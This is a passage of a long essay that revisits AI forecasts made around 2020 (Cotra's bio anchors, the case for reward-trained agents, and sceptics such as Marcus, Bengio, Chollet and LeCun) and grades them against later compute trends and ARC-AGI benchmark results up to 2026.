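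The 90% figure is a weak test of foresight because it covers every amount of computation up to 10^41 operations, and nobody will run an experiment that large. Her sketches of how training might go are a better test. In July 2020 she described a customer service system that would learn from a lot of internet text, then from transcripts of calls, and then by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. This is close to how OpenAI made ChatGPT. For programming, she suggested rewarding a language model when its code ran without errors and passed its tests, which is now a standard part of training.

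She proposed these for automating particular kinds of work, and thought they could probably handle more than 5% of what people are paid to do. Her "particularly salient" picture of a model that could transform the economy by itself involved a population of agents competing and cooperating for reward in simulated worlds, in episodes that would feel years long. The leading systems of 2026 came from the first route. Cotra was right that deep learning would keep producing more general systems, and she described the mechanism well, but she expected less from it than it delivered.

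### Why the date came out late

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a related model, also for Open Philanthropy. It used a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Davidson estimated that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would require 10,000 times more effective compute and take about three years. The model also included AI speeding up AI research, which made its median date about ten years earlier than Cotra's.

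In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) used the comparison to explain Cotra's error as well. In both models, effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, but the measured growth was about 10.7 times a year. The models' figures for spending and the price of computation were close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year in the models and about 200% in reality. A smaller error was not accounting for longer training runs.

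Training GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations, and the medium-horizon anchor was nearly twelve orders of magnitude higher. The table shows how long an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes at a constant growth rate, and how the result changes when only one of the errors is corrected.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 times | 22 |
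| Corrected computation only | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Corrected algorithms only | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the original growth rate gives a date of 2042 and the measured rate gives 2032. The ten-year difference shows how much the date depends on the growth rate, but neither date is a real forecast, because spending can't keep growing this fast for long.

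The faster growth in Epoch's figures, on its own, moves the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. The 2030 date, which Alexander attributes to those figures, also depends on a lower estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation. Crox cut that estimate from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32 after judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

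Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of roughly 70% a year.

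She then chose a slower rate because image classification had a clear benchmark that many researchers were working to improve, whereas nobody could directly measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments were reasonable, but the rate should have been faster. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slow on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, because researchers have already found the simple improvements. They had many more left to find at the frontier. Epoch AI now estimates that models become three times cheaper to develop each year, through better data and training techniques.

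In the constant-rate calculation, the study's own figure would have given 18 years instead of 22. So the downward adjustment added about four years to the result, and the choice of an easy task added about five more. Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms, at a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach that cap in just over six years, so anyone who corrected the rate would have had to raise the cap too.

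A sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes, would have shown how heavily the date depended on algorithmic progress. At the original growth rate, a tenfold error in an anchor changes the date by less than two years, whereas the error in algorithmic progress changed it by nine. Cotra did publish a spreadsheet that let readers enter their own numbers, and Hadshar entered those of 31 or 32 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) who had taken part in a 2022 tournament. Their median inputs moved the date to about 2090, mostly because they expected slower growth in spending and slower falls in price. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure that was already too low in 2023. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their forecast, like Cotra's, was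 for image classification.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified a related flaw in 2022. Cotra had used a wide range for the computation needed but single values for price and algorithmic progress, which made the model overconfident. Using ranges for those inputs too would probably have raised the model's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released.

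### The dispute over the report's merit

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, even a very wasteful way of building AI eventually becomes affordable. Cotra's price forecast was about right. But Nostalgebraist also pointed out that her forecast for algorithms came from one paper on image classifiers, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". This was a good criticism, because the algorithm forecast did the most to throw off the date, and it was the input she had studied least in her 169-page report.

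Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method altogether. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky thought the brain's computation was a very poor guide to how much a machine would need, because the machine would use its computation differently. He also expected researchers to find a new paradigm long before they could afford the amounts of computation in Cotra's larger anchors.

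Alexander replies that no such paradigm had arrived by February 2026 and that scaling had stayed fairly predictable. He credits Yudkowsky with a looser argument, that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning worked quickly or because someone found something better. On present evidence "before 2050" looks right, and the reason is that deep learning worked quickly. Yudkowsky's own date is harder to grade, because Alexander, in his earlier essay, could find little more than an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky had not made entirely seriously.

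Defenders of the report replied to Yudkowsky that it set a rough upper limit on the date, since a better method could only make the date earlier. That is true of the calculation, but Cotra also gave 2050 as her own median, so she meant it as an estimate as well as a limit.

One published reply to Alexander's review argues that he is too lenient on Cotra, because reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the one before, and much of its improvement came from thinking for longer before answering. Cotra's model didn't account for this. The criticism is fair, but longer thinking doesn't explain most of her error. Epoch's figures put growth in the efficiency and size of training at three times the rate she assumed, without counting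 any gain from longer thinking.

The same reply criticizes the averaging of anchors. Multiplying rough guesses together can give a decent answer when each is slightly off, because some errors cancel, but this fails if the method behind the guesses is unsound. The reply treats the nematodes as a sign that the method was unsound. Alexander says that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that the estimate barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor stays. If so, the nematodes barely affected the date or the support for it, and the result depended on whether one guess about brains and horizons was sound. Alexander admits that its apparent success may have been luck.

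Kokotajlo has supplied the best evidence that the model was useful. He recalls that around the time Cotra published her spreadsheet, he changed its numbers to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come before the numbers. Kokotajlo accepts that intuition played a large part, but says that working through the model changed his intuition. Yudkowsky is right that the model could not settle which date was better, but it did show which measurements would help, most importantly the rate at which algorithms for training frontier models were improving. In 2020 Cotra knew of only two attempts to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and neither covered language models.

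## The forecast that agents trained by reward would lead

Cotra's picture of agents competing and cooperating for reward in simulated worlds drew on a line of research that was very successful at the time. Its supporters expected general intelligence to come from RL in rich environments. To succeed in a complicated enough world, an agent has to see, remember, plan and deal with others. If it can learn these abilities by trial and error, nobody has to design each one separately. People usually cite three texts from 2019 to 2021 for this view, but only one of them forecasts which approach would reach general intelligence first.

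### What the supporters predicted

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use far more computation later overtook those programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

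Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, but his essay "The Bitter Lesson" never mentioned reinforcement learning or reward by name, and it gave no dates. Its examples include learning by self-play and deep learning for speech, which relies on huge training sets. A large language model fits its description of a general method as well as an agent trained by reward does. Only the ending points towards agents. Sutton wrote there that "we want AI agents that can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. GPT-3 contained a great deal of what people had discovered, so it fit that wish badly, but Sutton's forecast that general methods would keep beating hand-built knowledge was right.

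In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, compared two routes to AI as smart as people. On the "manual" route, researchers discover dozens or hundreds of building blocks, such as types of memory, attention and planning, and then a very large team works out how to combine them. On the other route, an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) learns as much of this as possible by itself. It searches for good network designs, learns how to learn, and generates its own training environments in a useful order. Clune thought it "more likely that the AI-GA path will produce general AI first", though with "high uncertainty". He expected the manual route to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term.

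He gave two main reasons. Learned systems had already replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision, and he expected the same to happen to learning methods themselves. An AI-GA could also use as much computation as anyone could supply. He added that the approach could work in principle because evolution had produced human intelligence in roughly this way, though with an "unfathomable" amount of computation.

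*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first was a hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find them again and social skill to stop other animals stealing them. Even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". That is a fair criticism of the hypothesis, which is a way of interpreting intelligence and would be hard to contradict with any new AI system.

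Silver and colleagues' second claim, which they called a conjecture, is closer to a forecast. They expected powerful RL agents in complex environments to "in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence", and wrote that, if this was correct, it was a complete pathway to general AI. But they set no date, specified no environment and gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They also did not say that RL would reach general AI before other methods.

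The journal received "Reward is enough" in November 2020, less than six months after GPT-3 came out, and the article cited the GPT-3 paper. It granted that predicting text had been a great success, but doubted that this would be enough for the full range of language abilities, because people use language to get things done and no collection of text covers every new situation. It argued that learning from any fixed set of data might only be enough for problems that the data already largely solved. Its example was that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

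### The evidence from games

In StarCraft II, the game AlphaStar played, each side runs an economy and an army while much of the map is hidden. There are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a network that first learned to imitate recorded human games, then joined a league of agents that played each other. Plain self-play can go in circles, with one strategy beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. The league reduced this problem by keeping old agents as opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a later version whose league also included agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. After 44 days of training, that version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

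OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with five copies of one network, each controlling one character on the team and taking about 20,000 actions per game. In training, it played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. After it beat the world champions, OpenAI let the public play against it, and Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure slightly overstates its record because it includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. OpenAI (2019) had expected the game to require sophisticated new algorithms, and was surprised to find that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". The version that beat the champions was trained with eight times as much computation as the one that lost to professionals in 2018.

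MuZero removed another apparent obstacle, the need to give a planning agent the rules of its environment. DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero could plan ahead at chess and Go because its designers had given it the rules, but real-world problems don't come with a complete set of rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) had MuZero learn a model of each game from play. The model converts the board or screen into an internal state. For any imagined move, it predicts the immediate reward, the likely final result and the best next moves. MuZero searches through many imagined moves before it chooses a real one, and training brings the model's predictions closer to the results of the search and the game. MuZero played the board games as well as AlphaZero and set a new record on the 57-game Atari benchmark.

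All three systems needed far more practice than a person does. The table converts MuZero's figures into playing time at 60 frames a second.

| System | Game | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, January 2019 version | StarCraft II, one of three races | Up to 200 years for each agent |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2, with 17 of 117 characters | About 45,000 years |
| MuZero | Each Atari game separately | 20 billion frames, or about 11 years |
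| MuZero Reanalyze, a more economical version | Each Atari game separately | 200 million frames, or about 39 days |

On this evidence, the forecast was reasonable in early 2020. General algorithms had beaten or matched the best human players at very different games, and they got better with more computation. It was unclear how a system that imitated people would outperform them, and language models still needed fine-tuning to do most tasks well.

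### Why general knowledge came from text first

The most obvious explanation for the forecast's failure is one OpenAI raised when it announced its Dota victory. RL needed so much experience that it could be "impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". A company can accumulate 45,000 years of Dota experience by running thousands of games at once, but it can't give a robot that much practice in a real kitchen.

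Rewards also provide little information for each action. If an agent learns only whether it won, it gets one result for about 20,000 actions in Dota, while a language model gets a right answer for every token. OpenAI's team therefore used its knowledge of the game to add rewards for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues considered these added rewards important to the success of training. The team also wrote rules by hand for some decisions, such as the order in which characters bought items. Silver and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewards provide little information, and replied that agents can also learn by predicting what they will observe. That is a good reply, but it means that much of the learning would come from prediction.

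The difficulty of gathering enough experience explains why RL was hard to use outside simulators, but not why its agents learned so little beyond their training tasks. OpenAI Five was a large experiment that took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation to train, although GPT-3 took several times as much. Yet OpenAI Five could only play Dota, whereas GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task. MuZero Reanalyze is a more direct test of whether the need for experience kept agents narrow, because it reduced that need by a factor of 100 by learning repeatedly from old games. Its median score on Atari was still more than seven times the human level, but the change only made learning Atari more efficient.

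Perhaps the environments were too narrow. Clune had warned in 2019 that "no amount of self-play in virtual soccer, Go, or Dota" would produce an agent that could drive, write poetry or do science. Two years later, DeepMind tested a version of his remedy in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and an agent gets a reward for every step on which its goal is met.

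The training program kept changing the tasks to suit the agent. It accepted a new task only if the agent did better on it than random actions would but hadn't yet mastered it. Removing this filter cut performance by about 65% in one experiment. Each agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps, which is about 850 years of play at normal speed.

The agents did generalise. They scored in every test task that a person could have solved, although scoring required only one rewarded step out of 900. On a set of tasks the researchers designed by hand, the final agent averaged 585 out of 900. The agents also managed hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either game. In one test, an agent had to reach a high floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it.

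XLand shows that more varied training can produce more general behaviour, but its own variety was limited. The movable objects came in three colours and four shapes, and the goals were logical formulas. An agent could master every possible task in XLand and still know nothing about medicine, law or the meaning of a sentence, because no task of that type contained such knowledge.

Weak transfer from one task to another was a related problem. DeepMind (2021) acknowledged that AlphaZero and the other well-known RL systems had to start training again for each new game. Stooke and colleagues made progress on this too. A trained XLand agent often improved dramatically after 100 million more steps on a new task, while an agent that started from nothing often failed completely. The extra training took about 30 minutes of computing but corresponded to about five months of play. By contrast, a GPT-3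 user could switch to a new task just by writing a new prompt.

That difference had much to do with GPT-3's training data. People had already had the experience and written down the results, so a model could learn about medicine without treating a patient. This explanation fits the evidence best, and even AlphaStar's results support it. Vinyals and colleagues tested a version that had only imitated human games, and it ranked above 84% of players before any RL. They used human games because an agent that had learned to fight with ground units would almost never discover by chance the thousands of precise steps needed to build and use aircraft well. OpenAI Five and MuZero learned without human games, so such records aren't always necessary. But both could practise in a complete simulation of their task, and nobody has such a simulation for general knowledge.

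DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned all of this by predicting recorded data, without RL, though many of the recordings came from RL agents that each specialised in one task. RL was therefore still a good way to produce individual skills, but prediction combined them in one system.

Silver and colleagues wrote that designers could give an agent some initial knowledge, but that "the difficulty of constructing useful prior knowledge" limited how much. They expected an agent in a rich world to learn most of what it needed from its own experience. Their clearest mistake in the article was not foreseeing that pretraining on text would be an easy way to construct a vast amount of prior knowledge.

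### How AI safety writing used the same picture

Some work on AI safety also assumed that advanced AI would learn by reward. In January 2019, DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's league could help make AI safer because it favoured reliable strategies. This treats an unsafe system as something like a player with an exploitable weakness. Cotra's 2020 report for a foundation concerned about the risks of AI is a weaker example, because she considered other routes besides simulated worlds.

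The assumption persisted after GPT-3. In January 2022, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) replied to Silver and colleagues on safety grounds. As the title indicates, it objected to using a single number as the reward. The objection concerns what sort of reward a general AI should have, which matters most if the AI learns mainly from reward. Three examples are too few to show how common the assumption was, and Kokotajlo's 2021 story already combined RL with language models.

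### The grade up to 2024

September 2024 is a natural cutoff for judging these forecasts because OpenAI's o1 then gave RL a much bigger role, which reopened the debate. Until then, the general expectation that agents trained by reward would lead had been wrong. The leading systems were language models that had learned mostly by predicting text. RL from human feedback helped turn them into assistants, but agents trained by reward alone were still specialized.

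Clune set no date for his forecast about which route would reach general AI first, so it remains open. He was right that systems designed by people would be more useful in the meantime, but for a reason he didn't expect. He thought the manual route would be slow because people would have to discover and combine a great many building blocks. People built GPT-3 from surprisingly few, by choosing a transformer and a simple training objective and then making the model much larger.

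Clune deserves some credit for another part of the paper, which described networks that, after training on many different tasks, learn a new one through their internal activity, without changing their parameters. Few-shot prompting works much like this. Clune expected researchers to train for the ability deliberately, but in GPT-3 it came from training to predict text.

The conjecture in *Reward is enough* also remains open, since nobody has trained an agent from scratch in an environment as rich as the natural world. Silver and colleagues were right that useful language systems would need more than prediction, because developers did add training based on the results of what a model wrote. But *Reward is enough* greatly underestimated how much a model could learn before that training began.

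## The forecast that deep learning would stall

Around 2020, a number of well-known researchers expected deep learning to stall, unlike supporters of bigger language models and of reward-trained agents. It had mastered images and speech, but they thought it would fail at reasoning and common sense unless someone added explicit symbols, a slower style of thinking, or a model of the physical world learned from video. Others expected the whole approach to lose its lead, as earlier approaches to AI had.

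### Marcus and the missing model of the world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published the fullest case for this forecast in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) argued for "robust" AI, which reliably applies what it knows to a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult does. Existing systems had what he called pointillistic intelligence, working in many cases but failing unpredictably in others that looked similar.

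One of Marcus's main examples was an experiment from 1998. He trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it 1111, it typically output 1110. A person sees after a few examples that the rule is to repeat the input, and applies it to every digit. The network treated each digit separately, and the last digit had always been 0 in training. Adding layers did not help. Ordinary software avoids the problem by using variables. An instruction such as y = x + 2 works for every number, including ones the program has never processed. Marcus concluded that AI needed operations on variables, or symbol manipulation, as well as learning.

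That network was much simpler than a transformer, which avoids this problem by using the same parameters at every position in a sequence. Marcus knew that transformers had ways round such problems, but he expected them to fail eventually without something extra. His evidence was GPT-2's responses to descriptions of everyday situations. When he wrote that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". When he wrote that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but GPT-2 had not kept track of the situation. More data did not seem to solve the problem. Google's Meena chatbot had trained on almost ten times as much text, yet it named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines.

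Marcus wanted AI to have a hybrid design that combined learning with symbols. He also wanted it to have a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, tools for reasoning, and "cognitive models", which are continually updated records of the people and things in a situation. He pointed out that some of the most successful systems were already hybrids. AlphaGo, for example, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

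Marcus also had a good reply to Sutton, whose examples of general methods beating human knowledge came from games, speech and object recognition. Marcus called these closed-ended domains and argued that common sense was different because it had no fixed boundaries. In February 2020, no purely learned system had done well enough outside closed-ended domains to refute him.

Marcus's central claim was that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". This is hard to grade, because if a neural network performs well, someone can always say it must have formed such models internally. Marcus anticipated a version of this reply and rejected it for the game-playing systems of the time, arguing that they coped badly with new circumstances. He made a clearer forecast about reasoning, writing that waiting for it to emerge from larger and larger training sets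 "is like waiting for a miracle".

Marcus's prompts never became a scored benchmark, so there is no record of scores over time. When he and his co-author Ernest Davis tried similar questions on GPT-3 in August 2020, they still found many failures. Leading models now answer such questions routinely, but that alone proves little because the prompts have been public for years and may be in the training data. Better evidence comes from tasks that a system could not do by memorising answers or only matching words to other words. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed, in which a player has to remember places, characters and possessions for many hours.

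The forecast about reasoning was therefore wrong, even if RL produced part of the improvement. He also predicted that "within a few years" many people would wonder why deep learning had tried to do without symbol manipulation. His timing was off, since the most celebrated AI product in 2023 was a chatbot built on a transformer, with no built-in symbol manipulation. People still disagree about whether the tools and proof checkers that models now use make them hybrids.

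Marcus's complaint about reliability held up for longer. In December 2022 he made seven predictions about GPT-4, including that it would reason unreliably and often make things up. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), he judged that they had largely held for every model released in 2024, with one still undecided. He was right that errors would persist, but models kept improving despite them, so the persistence of errors does not show that deep learning stalled.

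### Bengio and slower thinking

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, agreed with much of this diagnosis. Marcus quotes an article in which Bengio and his colleagues wrote that current methods "seem weak" when they have to generalise beyond the kind of data they were trained on. But Bengio disagreed with Marcus about the solution. In December 2019 he gave a talk called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking that is easier to put into words (System 2). Bengio thought deep learning had become good at the first, and he wanted neural networks to learn the second as well, without attaching a classical symbolic program to them.

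Bengio proposed a way to learn causes from changes in the data. For example, a network learning how altitude and temperature are related could learn how common each altitude is and how altitude affects temperature, or it could learn how common each temperature is and how to infer altitude from it. Both descriptions fit the data from one country equally well. In a country with more mountains, the first needs only a new set of altitudes, because altitude still affects temperature in the same way, while the second needs changes to both of its parts. The description that adapts faster is therefore probably the one that runs from cause to effect. Bengio also worked on networks made of separate modules, so that a change in the world would affect only a few of them.

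Marcus liked Bengio's ideas but thought that "stronger medicine may be needed". So far the outcome favours Bengio, who gave no date for his forecast. Reasoning models do slow, step-by-step work inside a neural network, which is close to what he asked for. He was mostly wrong about the mechanism, though, because developers added reinforcement learning to the ordinary transformer and used no special modules to handle causes.

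### Chollet's test of new problems

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought the field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at individual tasks. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can make a program reach almost any level of skill at a task, so a high score at Dota 2 or chess is weak evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. He suggested, for instance, training an AI on 16 Dota characters and then measuring how quickly it mastered new ones, since a strong human player can often use a new character well at the first attempt.

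He turned the definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide one shape until it touches another. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to produce its partner exactly. The tasks need no language or facts about the world, only what Chollet considered close to innate human knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a small number, or inside and outside. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret so that nobody could prepare for them. Three people with high IQs took the test separately, and each task was solved by at least one of them.

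Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)". He suggested treating it as program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits some examples. A researcher would first design a small programming language for ideas such as symmetry and counting. The solver would generate many short programs in this language, keep those that turned every example input into the right output, and choose among them by simplicity or likelihood. He thought designing the language was "critical to general AI progress".

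He did not predict that deep learning would never solve ARC. He called his claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative" and warned that the test might be solvable through shortcuts. He also criticised its format as too closed and suggested a version in which the test-taker could ask for more examples and get feedback.

### ARC scores from 2020 to 2026

For several years the results supported Chollet's view. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first public contest in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks. Its program searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, much as Chollet had suggested but with little learning, and most serious entries for the next three years took the same approach. Years of scaling language models raised their scores only slightly, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in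 2024.

Deep learning caught up in 2024. The best contest entry that year used test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in each puzzle before the network answers. In December OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored higher. The organisers had been preparing a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and in March 2026 they released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment.

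| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner, using program search | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry, using test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning retained |
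| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the official score table, which also lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Contest entries are not directly comparable with these models, because they must run offline on modest hardware. Even so, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% mark needed for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2, a year after the winner scored 24%.

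The most striking part is how fast models improved on ARC-AGI-3. When it came out, people scored 100% and the best model scored about 0.5%. *Tycho* (2026) gives a best verified score of 1.52% for models released up to June. GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the record to 7.8%, and The Decoder reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, found that leading models did far worse on the second and third versions of ARC-AGI than on the first. Eight months later, leading models had nearly perfect scores on all three.

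Part of the jump came from how the organisers ran the models. Their standard setup keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward. The newer provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, which was also cheaper to run ($19,000 against $26,000). OpenAI had complained in July that the standard setup was holding its models back, and tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing those two settings. The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning, and it gives the model no information about the games. But even 62.7% is far above the earlier 0.51%, so the choice of setup does not affect the broad conclusion.

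A more serious objection is that models may have become familiar with this type of puzzle. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) discusses a test of Opus 5 on unseen puzzles of the same kind, where its fourfold lead on ARC-AGI-3 shrank to a statistical tie with two other models. In one of these puzzles, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. Chollet had warned about this kind of skill, which comes from training on similar tasks rather than from an ability to learn new ones. This weakens the case that Opus 5 was much better than its rivals at learning something new, but it does not explain how several developers' models came to finish nearly every game.

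Chollet was right that the deep learning of 2019 could not solve ARC, and that making language models bigger would not be enough for years. His sketch of a solution has partly held up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several agents each write and test programs that turn one grid into another, and another agent inspects and revises the results. This is recognisably program synthesis. However, the search relies on a pretrained language model that can already program and, to some extent, recognise symmetrical shapes, so nobody had to finish the special language that Chollet considered critical.

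World models written as programs have also helped on ARC-AGI-3. *Tycho* describes such a system, built around Opus 5, which in July 2026 became the first to get a perfect score on the 25 public games, using 6,641 actions. By November, about four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra could do the same without that extra structure, using only the provider adapter and 6,147 actions.

Chollet's largest claim was that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. This is hard to confirm because language models were already writing software and solving open mathematical problems while they scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-3, so they did not need a high score to be useful. Their uneven record fits Marcus's description of pointillistic intelligence, but the gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed within months.

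### LeCun and learning from video

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, was a different kind of sceptic, who believed firmly in deep learning. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry, supervised learning as the icing, and unsupervised learning, which he later renamed self-supervised learning, as the cake itself. He based the comparison on how much information a system gets from each kind of training. A reward provides a few bits occasionally, a human label provides about 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the missing part of a video provides millions.

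By 2019 language models were good evidence for LeCun's cake analogy, but he did not think text would be enough. In *Self-supervised learning: The dark matter of intelligence* (March 2021), he and Ishan Misra argued that babies learn how the world works largely by observation, and that this background knowledge is what people call common sense. They also explained why prediction had worked so much better for text than for video. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and a network that has to choose one tends to average the possibilities into a blur. LeCun proposed, most fully in 2022, that networks should instead predict an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details such as the movement of each leaf. A network that could predict the results of its own actions in this way would have a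 world model it could use to plan.

In October 2020 he compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the Moon by building high-altitude aircraft. He said the aircraft might break altitude records, but reaching the Moon would require a different machine.

LeCun predicted the learning signal more accurately than anyone else in this group. By 2016 he had forecast that self-supervised pretraining would become the foundation of the leading systems, with supervised and reinforcement learning on top, and it did. But he underestimated how much models could learn from text. In a January 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object that moves when someone pushes the table it sits on. He thought no text explained this and no future GPT would learn it from text. Later models easily and correctly say that the object will move, although many of them have also trained on images, and the example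 soon became famous enough to appear in their training text.

Robotics provides better evidence for the forecast that deep learning would stall. As of January 2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could get around a cluttered house and manage a single step, which a small child does without thinking. A model that had learned physical common sense from text ought to make this easier. But Brooks blames missing hardware and training methods that ignore forces and inertia, and he does not think more video would solve the problem. He is also unimpressed by the current enthusiasm for world models, and calls it "wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars learning one from a video game whose source code already contains it.

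LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models. He gave no date for his forecast that they will be needed, so it could still prove right, but it was wrong about what would lead the field in the first half of the 2020s.

### The prediction from 16,625 papers

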